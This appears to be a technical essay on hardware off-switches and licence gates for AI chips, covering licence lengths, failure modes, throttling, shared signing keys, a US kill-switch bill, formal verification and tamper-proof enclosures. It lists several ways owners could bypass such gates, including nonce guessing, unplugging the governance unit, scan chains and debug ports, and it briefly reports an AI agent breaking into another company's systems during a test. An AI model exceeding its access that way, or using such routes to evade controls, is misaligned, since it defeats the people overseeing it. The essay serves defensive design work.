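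That figure is for a typical nonce, but some nonces pick mostly bits that the forger already knows. If the block issued a new nonce after every wrong guess, a forger would succeed once in about 1.8 million attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.75⁵⁰). This would take about six weeks, allowing one second for each nonce and another for each check. Keeping the same nonce until the correct licence arrives, even through a restart, would remove this advantage.

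### How long should a licence last?

A chip stops receiving licences if it loses contact with the authoriser or if the authoriser decides to stop it. In both cases, it runs until its allowance is gone. Any time allowed for repairing a broken connection therefore also lets a blocked user keep computing.

Suppose a chip's licence is renewed every *R* days, and each renewal resets the time remaining to *L* days. Just before a renewal, the chip has *L* − *R* days left, so it can keep running through any outage up to that long. A decision to block it can take up to *L* days to work. With a seven-day licence renewed daily, the chip can run through outages of up to six days, and a block takes effect after six to seven days. Renewing more often narrows the gap between the two times, but a block still can't take effect sooner than the longest outage the chip is built to survive.

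How much this matters depends on the size of the cluster. The table assumes 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and renew their permission when half of it is gone.

| Licence length | Outage it always survives | Longest delay before a block works | Operations possible during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
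| 6 days | 3 days | 6 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

With a 30-day licence, the cluster could complete an entire training run of 10²⁶ operations after the authoriser had decided to stop it. The same delay would hardly matter for a stolen shipment of a few hundred chips. It would make sense to give larger clusters shorter licences, but somebody would then have to check which chips belong to which cluster.

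Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore communication by satellite or even to carry the nonces and licences on storage devices. This seems about right for dealing with theft and smuggling but is slow for an emergency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such licences in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", but a pause that relied on expiry alone would take effect gradually, and would not reach all the world's chips until the longest remaining licence expired.

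Under the 2024 design, owners could stretch that time by saving up unused licences. A chip with five spare six-day licences could run for another month. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. The 2025 design prevents this saving because each licence works only with the block's current nonce, but an owner could still add several renewals to the allowance in quick succession. To prevent that, the authoriser has to limit how often it renews, or the block has to cap its allowance.

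Both allowances also run out after a set amount of computation rather than on a set date. If the owner runs the chip at half speed, the licence lasts twice as long but allows the same total computation. An authoriser that wants all use to end by a certain day also needs a trustworthy clock on the chip.

A long licence gives no protection against a power cut. The embedded off-switch starts from zero whenever the power returns, so a data centre that loses both its power and its outside connection will stay off until new licences are delivered, even if it had weeks of allowance left. The firmware version can restart by itself if it has a spare licence in storage, but stored licences would also let its owner ignore a block. Saving the allowance through a power cut would solve the problem for both designs, but it requires memory that the chip can update constantly and the owner can't rewrite.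 The fuses and antifuses in Petrie's designs can't store a changing allowance this way because each one changes only once.

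## When the verdict is late, missing or wrong

A chip can end up without permission because its licence has expired, or because the governance unit has crashed, lost its connection or returned the wrong verdict. The gate must still handle the waiting work, and on a large cluster its response can cause more disruption than the ordinary delay of checking.

### Failing closed and failing open

Google Cloud had an outage on 12 June 2025 when Service Control, a program that checks requests to Google's services against quotas and other policies, crashed repeatedly. In Google's account, which Willison (2025) quotes, a new policy with blank fields spread to every region within seconds. Service Control had no code to handle the blanks, so it crashed each time it restarted and read the policy. Google then decided to make Service Control fail open, so that requests go through when a check fails, according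 to a copy of the incident report posted by the software company Ventrata.

Failing open makes sense for a quota. A customer who exceeds the quota during an outage uses some extra capacity, which Google can probably bill for later. But the owner of an AI chip may be the party the rules restrict, and if the gate failed open, the owner could bypass it by unplugging the cable to the governance unit.

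Suppose an outage leaves 10,000 chips without a verdict, each chip costs $2 an hour, and an hour of forbidden work would do $10 million of harm. If the gate fails closed, the chips sit idle, which costs $20,000 an hour. If it fails open, the chips keep running, and the expected cost is *p* × $10 million, where *p* is the chance that somebody runs forbidden work in that hour. Failing open is cheaper only if *p* is below 0.2%. But *p* depends on the design, because once people know that the gate fails open, anyone with forbidden work has a reason to wait for an outage or cause one.

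Failing open is defensible when the harm is small or reversible and the restricted party can't cause the failure. It is also defensible when stopping is dangerous, as it might be for a chip in a medical scanner. A cap on AI training should fail closed, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a finished model.

A middle option is to always allow some baseline of computation, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. This might cover small clusters with little network bandwidth, or any workload that certain authorities have ever approved, such as running a model they considered safe. Aarne and Petrie propose this baseline as protection against abusive rules, but a gate could also fall back on it during an outage. A hospital's approved model would keep running while a new training run waited. The owner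 would gain nothing by cutting the connection, since the chip would do only work that was already permitted. The drawback is that nobody could withdraw an approval if the model later turned out to be dangerous.

### Timeouts and restarts

A gate can't distinguish a slow verdict from a lost one, so it needs a timeout, a limit on how long a request may stay pending. If the limit is too short, the gate stops permitted work. If it is too long, the chip sits idle and other equipment may reset it.

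When the time runs out, the gate should delete the pending entry, so that a late allow verdict has nothing to match. It should then report an error that software can distinguish from a block verdict. The software can resubmit the work under a new number and nonce, preferably after a random delay, because 10,000 chips retrying at once could overload a governance unit that had just recovered.

Many chips have a watchdog, a timer that a working chip keeps resetting. If the chip hangs, the timer runs out and restarts it. A chip waiting for a verdict can look hung, so anyone who can delay verdicts may be able to trigger restarts. The chip must therefore restart in the blocked state, with the start signal off, no pending requests and no saved permission, before any firmware runs. Otherwise, someone could open the gate by delaying a verdict. Petrie's embedded off-switch meets this requirement because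 its allowance starts at zero.

The governance unit needs a watchdog too, but a restart doesn't help if the stored rules caused the crash, as Google found. After, say, three failed starts, falling back on the baseline is safer than returning to a saved copy of the previous signed rules, because those may be looser and an attacker could get them by crashing the unit three times.

Google had released the faulty code one region at a time, but the part that failed ran only when the bad policy reached every region at once. Google now plans to spread such data gradually too. New rules for a gate should also go to a few chips first, although this would delay an urgent restriction. Some customers' monitoring also ran on Google Cloud and failed, so those customers had no sign of the outage. An alarm for a failed gate should therefore run on a different machine from the gate.

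### A deadlock

A deadlock occurs when two parts of a machine each wait for the other. Suppose the host processor and the governance unit share a memory bus that handles one transfer at a time.

1. The host starts to submit a kernel over the bus. The gate doesn't accept the transfer yet, so the transfer occupies the bus.
2. The gate notifies the governance unit over a separate wire.
3. The governance unit needs to read the kernel's code from memory, so it requests the bus.
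4. The bus can't serve the governance unit until the host's transfer finishes.
5. The host's transfer can't finish until the governance unit returns a verdict.

A timeout ends the wait, but the same thing happens when the host retries. The fault may also be hard to find in testing, because the governance unit doesn't use the bus when it has a cached verdict for the kernel. A test that repeats a few familiar kernels could pass every time.

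To avoid deadlock, the governance unit must be able to reach and deliver a verdict without using anything that a waiting host can hold, including buses, memory, clocks, queues and software on the host. The simplest solution is to give the unit its own memory and wires.

If submissions and verdicts must share a bus, the gate can copy the whole submission into its own buffer and finish the transfer before it requests a verdict. This leaves the bus free while the kernel waits in the buffer. When the buffer is full, the gate has to refuse new submissions with an error, because stalling them would occupy the bus again. Verdicts also need a separate channel from requests, because a queue full of requests could block the verdict needed to empty it.

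An engineer can check a design for deadlock by drawing an arrow from each component to everything it may have to wait for. If the arrows never form a loop, the design can't deadlock.

On a cluster, several chips can end up waiting for each other in a loop. For example, the governance unit might hold chip B's next kernel until chip A reports that its current kernel has finished, while chip A's kernel is waiting for data from the kernel being held. The unit should therefore approve kernels together if they exchange data with each other.

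### One false block among 10,000 chips

The chips in a large training run are usually synchronized. Each processes its share of the data, they combine their results, and none can start the next step until all have finished. Wrongly blocking one chip can therefore stop the whole cluster.

If each of 10,000 chips has a one-in-a-million chance of a false block per step, the chance that at least one is blocked is

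1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

About one step in a hundred is interrupted. If each step takes 10 seconds, that is one interruption about every 17 minutes.

An interruption wastes almost no time if the software can resubmit the kernel and get a correct verdict a millisecond later. It wastes much more if the job fails and has to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Saving more often reduces the work repeated after a failure but adds to the time spent saving. A formula that John Young published in 1974 gives the best interval between checkpoints as approximately √(2*SM*), where *S* is the time needed to save a checkpoint and *M* is the average time between interruptions. With *S* = 5 seconds and *M* = 1,000 seconds, the interval is about 100 seconds.

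It would then spend about 5% of its time saving and another 5% repeating lost work. If each restart takes a minute, restarts add 6%.

| Chance of a false block per chip per step | Steps interrupted | Time between interruptions | Best checkpoint interval | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 17 minutes | 100 seconds | About 16% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 2.8 hours | 5.3 minutes | About 4% |
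| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 28 hours | 17 minutes | About 1% |

If a step contains 10,000 kernels per chip and each needs its own verdict, limiting the chance of a false block to one in a million per step allows only one false block in 10 billion verdicts. A classifier that wrongly flags a few percent of permitted work would interrupt almost every step.

The calculation treats errors on different chips as independent. That is reasonable for random faults, which a retry usually fixes. But the chips mostly run the same kernels, so a rule that misjudges one kernel will probably block all 10,000 chips at once, and will do so again on every retry.

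Spare chips help with random false blocks. If each false block locks a chip until somebody inspects it a day later, about 86 chips will be out of use at any time in the case shown in the first row of the table. Around 115 spares, a little over 1% of the cluster, would cover most of the variation in that number. If an inspection took only an hour, about ten spares would be enough. Spares don't help when the rule itself is bad, because it would block them too.

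If a bad rule blocks a kernel, the operator needs a way to appeal. They should be able to save a checkpoint while the appeal is pending, so the gate has to allow the kernels that write checkpoints. Somebody with authority over the rules has to examine the blocked kernel and either uphold the block or sign a correction. A checkpoint limits the work lost during a long appeal, but the chips still sit idle.

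### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A false alarm would be less disruptive if the response were milder than a halt, such as throttling. In work published in July 2026, Ma and Forzani's team at Princeton University simulated throttling on an A100 using Accel-Sim, which models a GPU cycle by cycle.

They ran kernels for reading a prompt (prefill) and for generating an answer one token at a time (decode). They cut each resource in steps, down to one eighth of normal, or raised delays up to eightfold. They chose four of the candidate mechanisms. Three act on the L2 cache, which the whole chip shares, and the fourth acts on shared memory, a small, fast store inside each of the blocks that run kernels.

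| Mechanism | How it slows the chip | Performance lost in prefill | Performance lost in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | Keeps new data out of part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 delay | Holds each request for extra cycles | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 response rate | Limits how often the cache can reply | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access | Lets fewer of the 32 memory banks work at once | 63% | 17% | 0 |

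The losses are for the largest cut. Prefill reuses a lot of cached data, so it slows down when the cache shrinks, but it has enough other calculations to keep the chip busy during a delay. Decode does too little calculation for each piece of data it reads to do the same.

The mechanisms need little extra hardware because they adapt circuits that chip designers already use. The L2 delay, for example, needs a 256-bit buffer and an 11-bit counter in each of the cache's 40 banks, for a total of (256 + 11) × 40 = 10,680 flip-flops. These counts exclude wiring and logic that doesn't store data.

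Changing the setting takes one cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. In prefill, performance settled about 5,000 cycles after a cut to shared-memory access, 5,000 to 7,000 after a cut to the response rate, and about 80,000 after a cut to L2 size. The L2 cut takes longest because data already in the restricted part of the cache stays usable until something replaces it. Ma and Forzani convert 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1,410 MHz they take about 57 microseconds.

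The three L2 mechanisms slowed six other GPU programs, including scientific and graphics work, far less than they slowed the language-model kernels. The shared-memory mechanism was nearly as selective, except on one physics program. Switching off cores slowed almost every program.

Which mechanism works best also depends on the batch size, the number of inputs or tokens the chip processes together. The L2 delay works best on small batches and the other three work best on large ones, with the switch occurring between batch sizes of 512 and 1,024. An operator could therefore avoid much of the slowdown from restricting one resource by changing the batch size. Applying two mechanisms together should prevent this, though most pairs slow the chip less than their separate effects would suggest.

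These results are promising, but they come from a simulation of one older chip running inference. Ma and Forzani estimated whole-model performance by adding up the results for the main kernels. They expect similar results on newer GPUs because those also depend heavily on memory. They don't address how to detect dangerous behaviour.

Even if the slowdown works as simulated, the chip can still finish the computation. With 80% less performance, it takes five times as long. A 100-day training run would take 500 days, or 100 days on five times as many chips. An AI agent that needs one second to write a command that deletes a database would need five, but could still delete it. Ma and Forzani aim to allow time for an investigation, or to force an AI system to switch to a weaker model.

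Slowing chips could still be useful alongside a gate. If each false block in the first row of the cluster table slowed one chip to a fifth of its speed for a single step, 1% of steps would take 50 seconds instead of 10. The run would take about 4% longer, compared with 16% for restarts, and no work would be lost. But if the chip stayed slow until somebody intervened, it would slow the whole cluster to the same pace. A gate could also let work continue at a fifth of normal speed while the governance unit is down. That would limit forbidden computation during an outage, but not prevent it.

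### Who should be able to block

Better engineering can reduce false blocks, but a block can also be deliberate. After a Chinese regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its chips, the company's chief security officer published a statement against such controls in August 2025, MLex reported in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure in hardware used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. NVIDIA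 does not object to software that can disable a device, as long as the user controls that software.

NVIDIA's worry about a single point of failure is sound, though the company also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers. The risk depends on the design. If a chip stops when it receives a signed "off" command, a thief with the signing key can shut down every chip. If it stops when its licence runs out, a stolen key lets the thief run chips but not stop them. To stop them, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or block new licences until the existing ones run out. The Clipper Chip is also an imperfect comparison, since it exposed private messages, while an off-switch need not reveal any data.

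Aarne and Petrie accept that governments could abuse the power that licences give them over individual users. They would put the controls only on specialised AI chips, not on personal devices. They also suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of those states refused.

This protects against wrongful blocks but makes key theft more dangerous. Petrie defends against theft in the opposite way, by requiring several parties to cooperate on each licence. The table compares the options for five key-holders. It assumes that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a licence, and a separate 10% chance of losing its key to the same thief.

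| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance that the thief can issue licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |

Three of five looks like a good compromise, but real key-holders aren't independent, since allied governments may refuse together. The percentages also don't capture a risk in the first row, where one lenient or careless state can keep a chip running while it does something dangerous. Sharing the keys is a good answer to NVIDIA's worry about a single point of failure, but the parties still have to decide whether they fear wrongful blocks more than dangerous work that nobody can stop.

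Aarne and Petrie also consider pairing two governance processors from rival blocs and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly allow forbidden work, but either could stop the chip by making its own processor disagree. If each processor caused one false block per million steps, the pair would cause about two per million.

### The US bill on shutdown orders

The case for a power to block became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a security test. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. Lieu called it "urgent, common sense legislation" (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

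The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users and shut it down completely. The responsible department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require milder measures, such as slowing the system or reducing its computing power.

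The department could issue an emergency order after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would carry out the order itself, and the department would then check that it had.

The bill therefore doesn't require a gate in the chip, and a company could comply with software alone. This avoids most of NVIDIA's objection, but it relies on the company to obey. The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day. A system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year would earn more than the fine, so a fine might not deter the largest companies. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

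Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The department then has five days to decide, and if it doesn't respond, the appeal fails. A wrongful shutdown could last a week before the department's deadline to decide. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others.

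In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

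## Proving the design and protecting the chip from tampering

Whoever uses the gate to block computations relies on its circuit working as intended on every chip. Engineers can prove a lot about the circuit before manufacture, but a proof covers only the design. Somebody also has to check that the finished chips match the design and prevent later tampering.

### What to prove

Before a computer can check a gate's requirements, someone has to state them exactly, often in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. In the table, G means "at every clock tick", X "at the next tick", F "now or at some later tick", and O "now or at some earlier tick". The symbol → means "if the first, then the second", ¬ means "not", and ∨ means "or". Each request has a number *r* that never repeats, and start(*r*) is true only on the tick when the gate releases that request's operation.

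| Property | In symbols |
|---|---|
| No operation starts without an earlier allow that matches it | G(start(*r*) → O allow(*r*)) |
| No allow works twice | G(start(*r*) → X G ¬start(*r*)) |
| A reset closes the gate | G(reset → X closed) |
| Every request gets a verdict or a declared timeout | G(request(*r*) → F(verdict(*r*) ∨ timeout(*r*))) |

The first property has a loophole, because an allow from before a reset still counts as an earlier allow. A designer can close it by requiring an allow since the last reset.

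The first three are safety properties, meaning something bad never happens. If a circuit violates one, it does so at a particular tick. The fourth is a liveness property, meaning something good eventually happens. No finite record can show a violation, since the verdict might still arrive on the next tick. If the designer requires the verdict within, say, 1,000 ticks, the fourth also becomes a safety property, which is usually easier to check.

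A gate that never opens satisfies the first three properties, and it can satisfy the fourth by letting every request time out. The designer therefore needs a fifth property, which requires that every allowed request eventually starts unless the host cancels it or the chip resets.

### Looking for a route round the gate

A model checker is a program that tries to prove a property for every possible sequence of inputs. Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *SecIC3*, build on an algorithm called IC3, which works roughly as follows:

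1. It describes the states that the circuit might reach from reset in one tick, two ticks and so on. A description may include states that are really out of reach, but it never omits a reachable one.
2. If a description includes a forbidden state, such as a start without an allow, the checker works backwards to see whether the circuit can get there from reset.
3. If it can, the checker outputs the steps that lead to the violation. If it can't, the checker rules out that state and similar ones, then continues.
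4. The proof is complete when the checker has an invariant, a statement that is true at reset, stays true at every tick and excludes every violation.

For a gate, part of the invariant might be that the start signal is on only in the released state.

Showing that the gate itself behaves correctly does not rule out a bypass through a distant part of the chip. One way to look for a bypass is to compare two copies of the design that receive different kernels but otherwise identical inputs, with the gate withholding approval in both. If the copies ever write different data to memory or the network, the kernel has affected the output without approval.

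Because the two copies are identical, Tan and colleagues' model checker applies each fact proved about one copy to the other, which ordinary model checkers don't do. It also adds a bit that records whether two corresponding registers differ. Without that bit, proving that two 64-bit registers always hold the same value takes at least 128 steps. These changes made proofs up to 49.3 times as fast, but the ten test designs were small. One was a multiplier with about 7,900 logic gates, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Tan and colleagues say that earlier formal security checks do not scale to real-world designs.

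Information-flow tracking uses only one copy of the design. Engineers mark data at a source as tainted, add logic that passes the mark to anything the data influences, and check whether the mark reaches a chosen destination, called the sink. To search for bypasses, they would treat the submitted kernel as the source and the accelerator's memory as the sink.

A rule for passing on the mark can raise false alarms if it ignores the values of other signals. Suppose the start signal is on only when a request is present and the allow signal is on. While the allow signal is off, the start signal stays off whatever the request contains. A crude rule would still taint the start signal, whereas a precise rule takes the allow signal's value into account.

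*Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that precise rules made simulation 144 times slower on the largest processor tested. The paper's tool uses precise rules only where crude ones cause false alarms. This cut the average simulation time across six open-source processors from about 35 times normal to 1.8 times. But a simulation covers only the programs that somebody runs, so it can find a bypass but can't prove that none exists.

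Path analysis lists the routes that an operation can take. In its simplest form, it searches the graph of the machine for ungated routes. The tool in *RTL2MμPATH* (Hsiao, Nikoleris and Khyzha, 2024) does a more detailed analysis for processors, finding a complete, formally verified set of the paths each instruction can take through the circuitry. For example, a load takes a different path depending on whether its data is in the cache. A similar tool for accelerators could list every way a kernel can start and check that each one passes through the gate.

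All these methods work best on small circuits, which is another reason to make an interlock the accelerator's only entrance.

### The micro-policies proofs

*Micro-Policies* (Azevedo de Amorim, Dénès and colleagues, 2015) proves that a monitor based on PUMP, which checks the tags on every instruction, can enforce its policies. The proof uses Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

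The proofs describe the monitor at three levels. The top level is an imaginary machine that cannot break the policy. The middle one has tags and a mathematical function that decides which instructions may run. The bottom one has PUMP's rule cache and its miss handler software. The proofs show that anything a lower machine does is also possible on the machine above it. So if a program tries to break the policy, the bottom machine halts before the violation has any outside effect.

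The team proved that the middle machine enforces four policies: memory safety, control-flow integrity, confinement of untrusted code, and sealing, which lets only the holder of a key use a sealed value. They also proved that tags can protect the monitor. Its code and data carry a special tag, and the miss handler halts the machine if an ordinary program tries to change them.

These results come close to what Anderson wanted from a reference monitor, but they depend on some large assumptions. The proof for the bottom machine assumes that the miss handler's machine code is correct. The team wrote and tested this code for the sealing policy but did not prove it correct. Their machine also has a single core, no interrupts and no other hardware running alongside it, such as a DMA engine. On a governance gate, the equivalent of the miss handler is the governance unit's software, which makes the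 most complicated decisions.

The proofs also concentrate on safety, so "a completely inert machine" would pass, as Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues point out. Their lower-level machines can halt permitted programs, for example when the tags use up too much memory. The researchers suggest testing whether the machine gets enough done.

### Flaws found in real designs

Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues (2018), in *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking*, applied the two-copy method to RocketChip, an open-source RISC-V processor with about 250,000 lines of design code. The copies differed only in a secret held in protected memory. In slightly simplified form, the property was:

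AG(protected ∧ state₁ = state₂ → AG visible₁ = visible₂)

AG means "at every tick of every possible run". If the secret is protected and both processors are in the same internal state, everything a program can observe must match on both from then on.

A search aimed mainly at timing leaks also found an ordinary locking bug in RocketChip, a RISC-V processor. RISC-V processors can store the limits of a protected memory region in registers and lock them until the next restart. When software locks the end of a region, the start should lock automatically. On RocketChip it didn't, so privileged software could move the start of a locked region. RocketChip's developers have since fixed this. A governance gate that keeps its limits in locked registers could have the same bug, and the owner could exploit it because the owner normally controls the privileged software.

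The proof took 35 minutes of computing and five hours of a person's time when the secret was only in main memory. When the cache also held a copy, the tool reported 20 cases in which the secret reached internal registers, which took about ten working days to deal with. The tool could follow this version for only nine clock ticks, so Fadiheh and colleagues used induction to show that the secret would go no further. They also assumed that the operating system would never leak the secret. A proof for a gate meant to restrain the chip's owner can't rely on that assumption, because the owner controls the operating system.

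*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more complete proof for a small Microsoft processor that uses CHERI's unforgeable memory references. The proof shows that the processor's reads and writes match the official description of its instructions however long it runs, and that it never gets stuck as long as memory responds within a fixed time.

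In the process, they found about 30 bugs, four of which could let a program exceed its memory permissions. In one case, the processor rejected an illegal load instruction and reported an error but sent the load to memory anyway. With unlucky timing, the result could corrupt another reference. The equivalent failure in a governance gate would be receiving a block verdict correctly but not stopping the operation.

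A check of the original Ibex processor, which had already been tested extensively, revealed a flaw. After one kind of change to its memory permissions, the processor still checked the next instruction against the old ones. A gate could likewise apply its old rules just after somebody tightens them.

CHERIoT-Ibex has a three-stage pipeline and no cache in its standard form, so it is far simpler than a GPU. But it may be about as complex as a small governance unit, which would make a proof of this kind realistic for the unit. Petrie and Aarne report that NVIDIA appears to have formally verified the security logic on its GPUs' small management cores.

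Formal proof works best alongside other methods. Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, looked for flaws that contest organisers had planted in OpenTitan. They combined formal checks with simulation, automated code review, language models and fuzzing (feeding a design many varied inputs), and found that different methods exposed different kinds of flaw.

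### What a proof leaves open

The specification may be wrong. *VeriSegue* (2026) describes AI-driven tests that compared five open-source designs, including processors and AI accelerators, with reference versions. The tests found 20 new causes of errors, six of them in the reference software. For example, a simulator for the Gemmini accelerator stored a setting with several options as true or false, which turned one option into another.

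Omissions are more dangerous for a gate. If the list of covered operations leaves out writes through the debug port, the gate can satisfy every property while the port stays open. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a way to use AI to write properties for a chip from a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses. This should help with known types of mistake, but it will probably miss any rule that is in neither the catalogue nor the specification.

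Test and debug modes are another common gap. Ploix and colleagues had to assume that nobody enters debug mode, because the official description doesn't cover it. They also left out memory bus errors, and their method can't detect leaks through timing, such as one that another team found in the same processor.

Factories often test chips by linking the storage bits into long chains, which lets testers set any bit. Someone could use such a chain to set a gate's state directly to "released". The proof should cover the test modes, or the manufacturer should permanently disable them in a way that inspectors can confirm.

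The finished chip may also differ from the design the engineers checked. Somebody could add a circuit while preparing the layout or at the factory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state bound by a treaty might weaken the chips while helping to design or make them. It might, for instance, place two wires so close together that one disturbs the other under certain conditions. A proof about the logic wouldn't detect this, because the logic doesn't include the distance between wires.

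An owner with the right equipment could alter a correctly made chip after delivery. How far owners would go depends on what they want and whether they mind getting caught. A company secretly breaking domestic rules can involve only a few trusted employees, though Petrie and Aarne note that dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state that openly leaves a treaty could put thousands of experts to work on its chips.

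### Secure enclosures

A secure enclosure surrounds the gate, the accelerator and the wires between them. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion and acts on it immediately.

Tamper evidence is simpler. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear inspections, and estimate that adapting existing methods to AI accelerators would take two to ten person-years. People have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips would be hard to do unnoticed. But the gate may already have failed by the time inspectors arrive. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues write in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024) that tamper evidence is useful only where inspectors have access and misuse doesn't need to be prevented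 immediately.

A tamper-responsive enclosure might have a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, which battery-backed sensors can detect even when the main power is off. The chip can then erase its keys and data to protect secrets, but to keep the gate in force it has to disable itself before the intruder can disable the gate. Capacitors could destroy critical parts with a surge of voltage, a method that might also work on existing accelerators. New chips could instead contain thousands of antifuses that permanently stop the circuits around them.

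A third option is to derive a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so that breaking in destroys the key. This needs no battery, but reading the key can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The key must also protect something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. If every chip uses the same firmware, one leaked copy could get them all running again.

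Certified products already exist for small security chips. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but don't know what it would cost per chip. A billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 chips, the example in Petrie's off-switch paper, could spend up to $100,000 on each. To deter such a project on cost alone, an enclosure would have to cost more than that to defeat.

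False alarms are also expensive when the response is permanent. If each accelerator's enclosure had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of triggering by mistake, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 100 a year. An attacker who could trigger the response remotely might destroy the whole cluster.

### Cooling and repair

An enclosure has to keep tools out while letting a lot of heat through. An NVIDIA B200 can give off 1,200 watts, far more than the small security chips that existing enclosures protect.

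Petrie and colleagues calculate what would happen if the heat had to pass through a solid copper wall 2 centimetres thick. For a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres, the temperature difference across the copper would be

(power × thickness) ÷ (conductivity × area) = (700 × 0.02) ÷ (401 × 0.00082) ≈ 43°C

If cooling kept the outside of the copper at 20°C, the chip would be at about 63°C. That is tolerable, but the calculation leaves out the extra thermal resistance where the surfaces meet. A wall half as thick would halve the temperature difference between the chip and the outside but leave less room for sensors.

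Another option is to put the cooling system inside the enclosure. Air could flow through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and radio sensors could detect changes to the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant has to cross the wall.

Repair is harder to reconcile with security, because a technician who can open the enclosure could also alter the chip. Accelerators fail often enough for this to matter. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems, though not all of these would have required someone to open a machine.

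Suppose each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing permanently each year. A sealed box with one accelerator has a 95% chance of lasting a year without a failure. For a sealed rack of 72, the chance is 0.95⁷², or about 2.5%. After five years, about 16 of the 72 would have failed.

| | One accelerator per enclosure | A whole rack per enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Has to fit closely around each type of accelerator | Can use standard rack dimensions, so probably quicker to deploy |
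| After one failure | The operator replaces one sealed unit | The rack runs with fewer accelerators, or somebody has to open it |
| After one successful break-in | The attacker reaches one accelerator | The attacker reaches all of them |

Operators could put spare accelerators in each rack and never open it, but at this failure rate about a fifth of the rack would have to be spare. Petrie and Aarne add that spares work better when the accelerators connect through central switches, as in NVIDIA's NVL72, than when they form a grid, as Google's do. A sealed unit for each accelerator looks better for a gate that must resist its owner, though it would take longer to design.

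### Auditing finished chips

Independent auditors can compare finished chips with a published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the governance unit's design and software open source, then scanning randomly chosen chips to see whether they match the design. This is much easier for a small separate chip than for a whole accelerator, whose maker will want to keep its design secret. Enclosures are harder to audit openly because their makers usually keep the sensor details secret.

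If the governance chip is separate from the accelerator, somebody could divert accelerators from the supply chain before that chip is installed. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two cryptographically, so that each accelerator runs only with its own governance chip.

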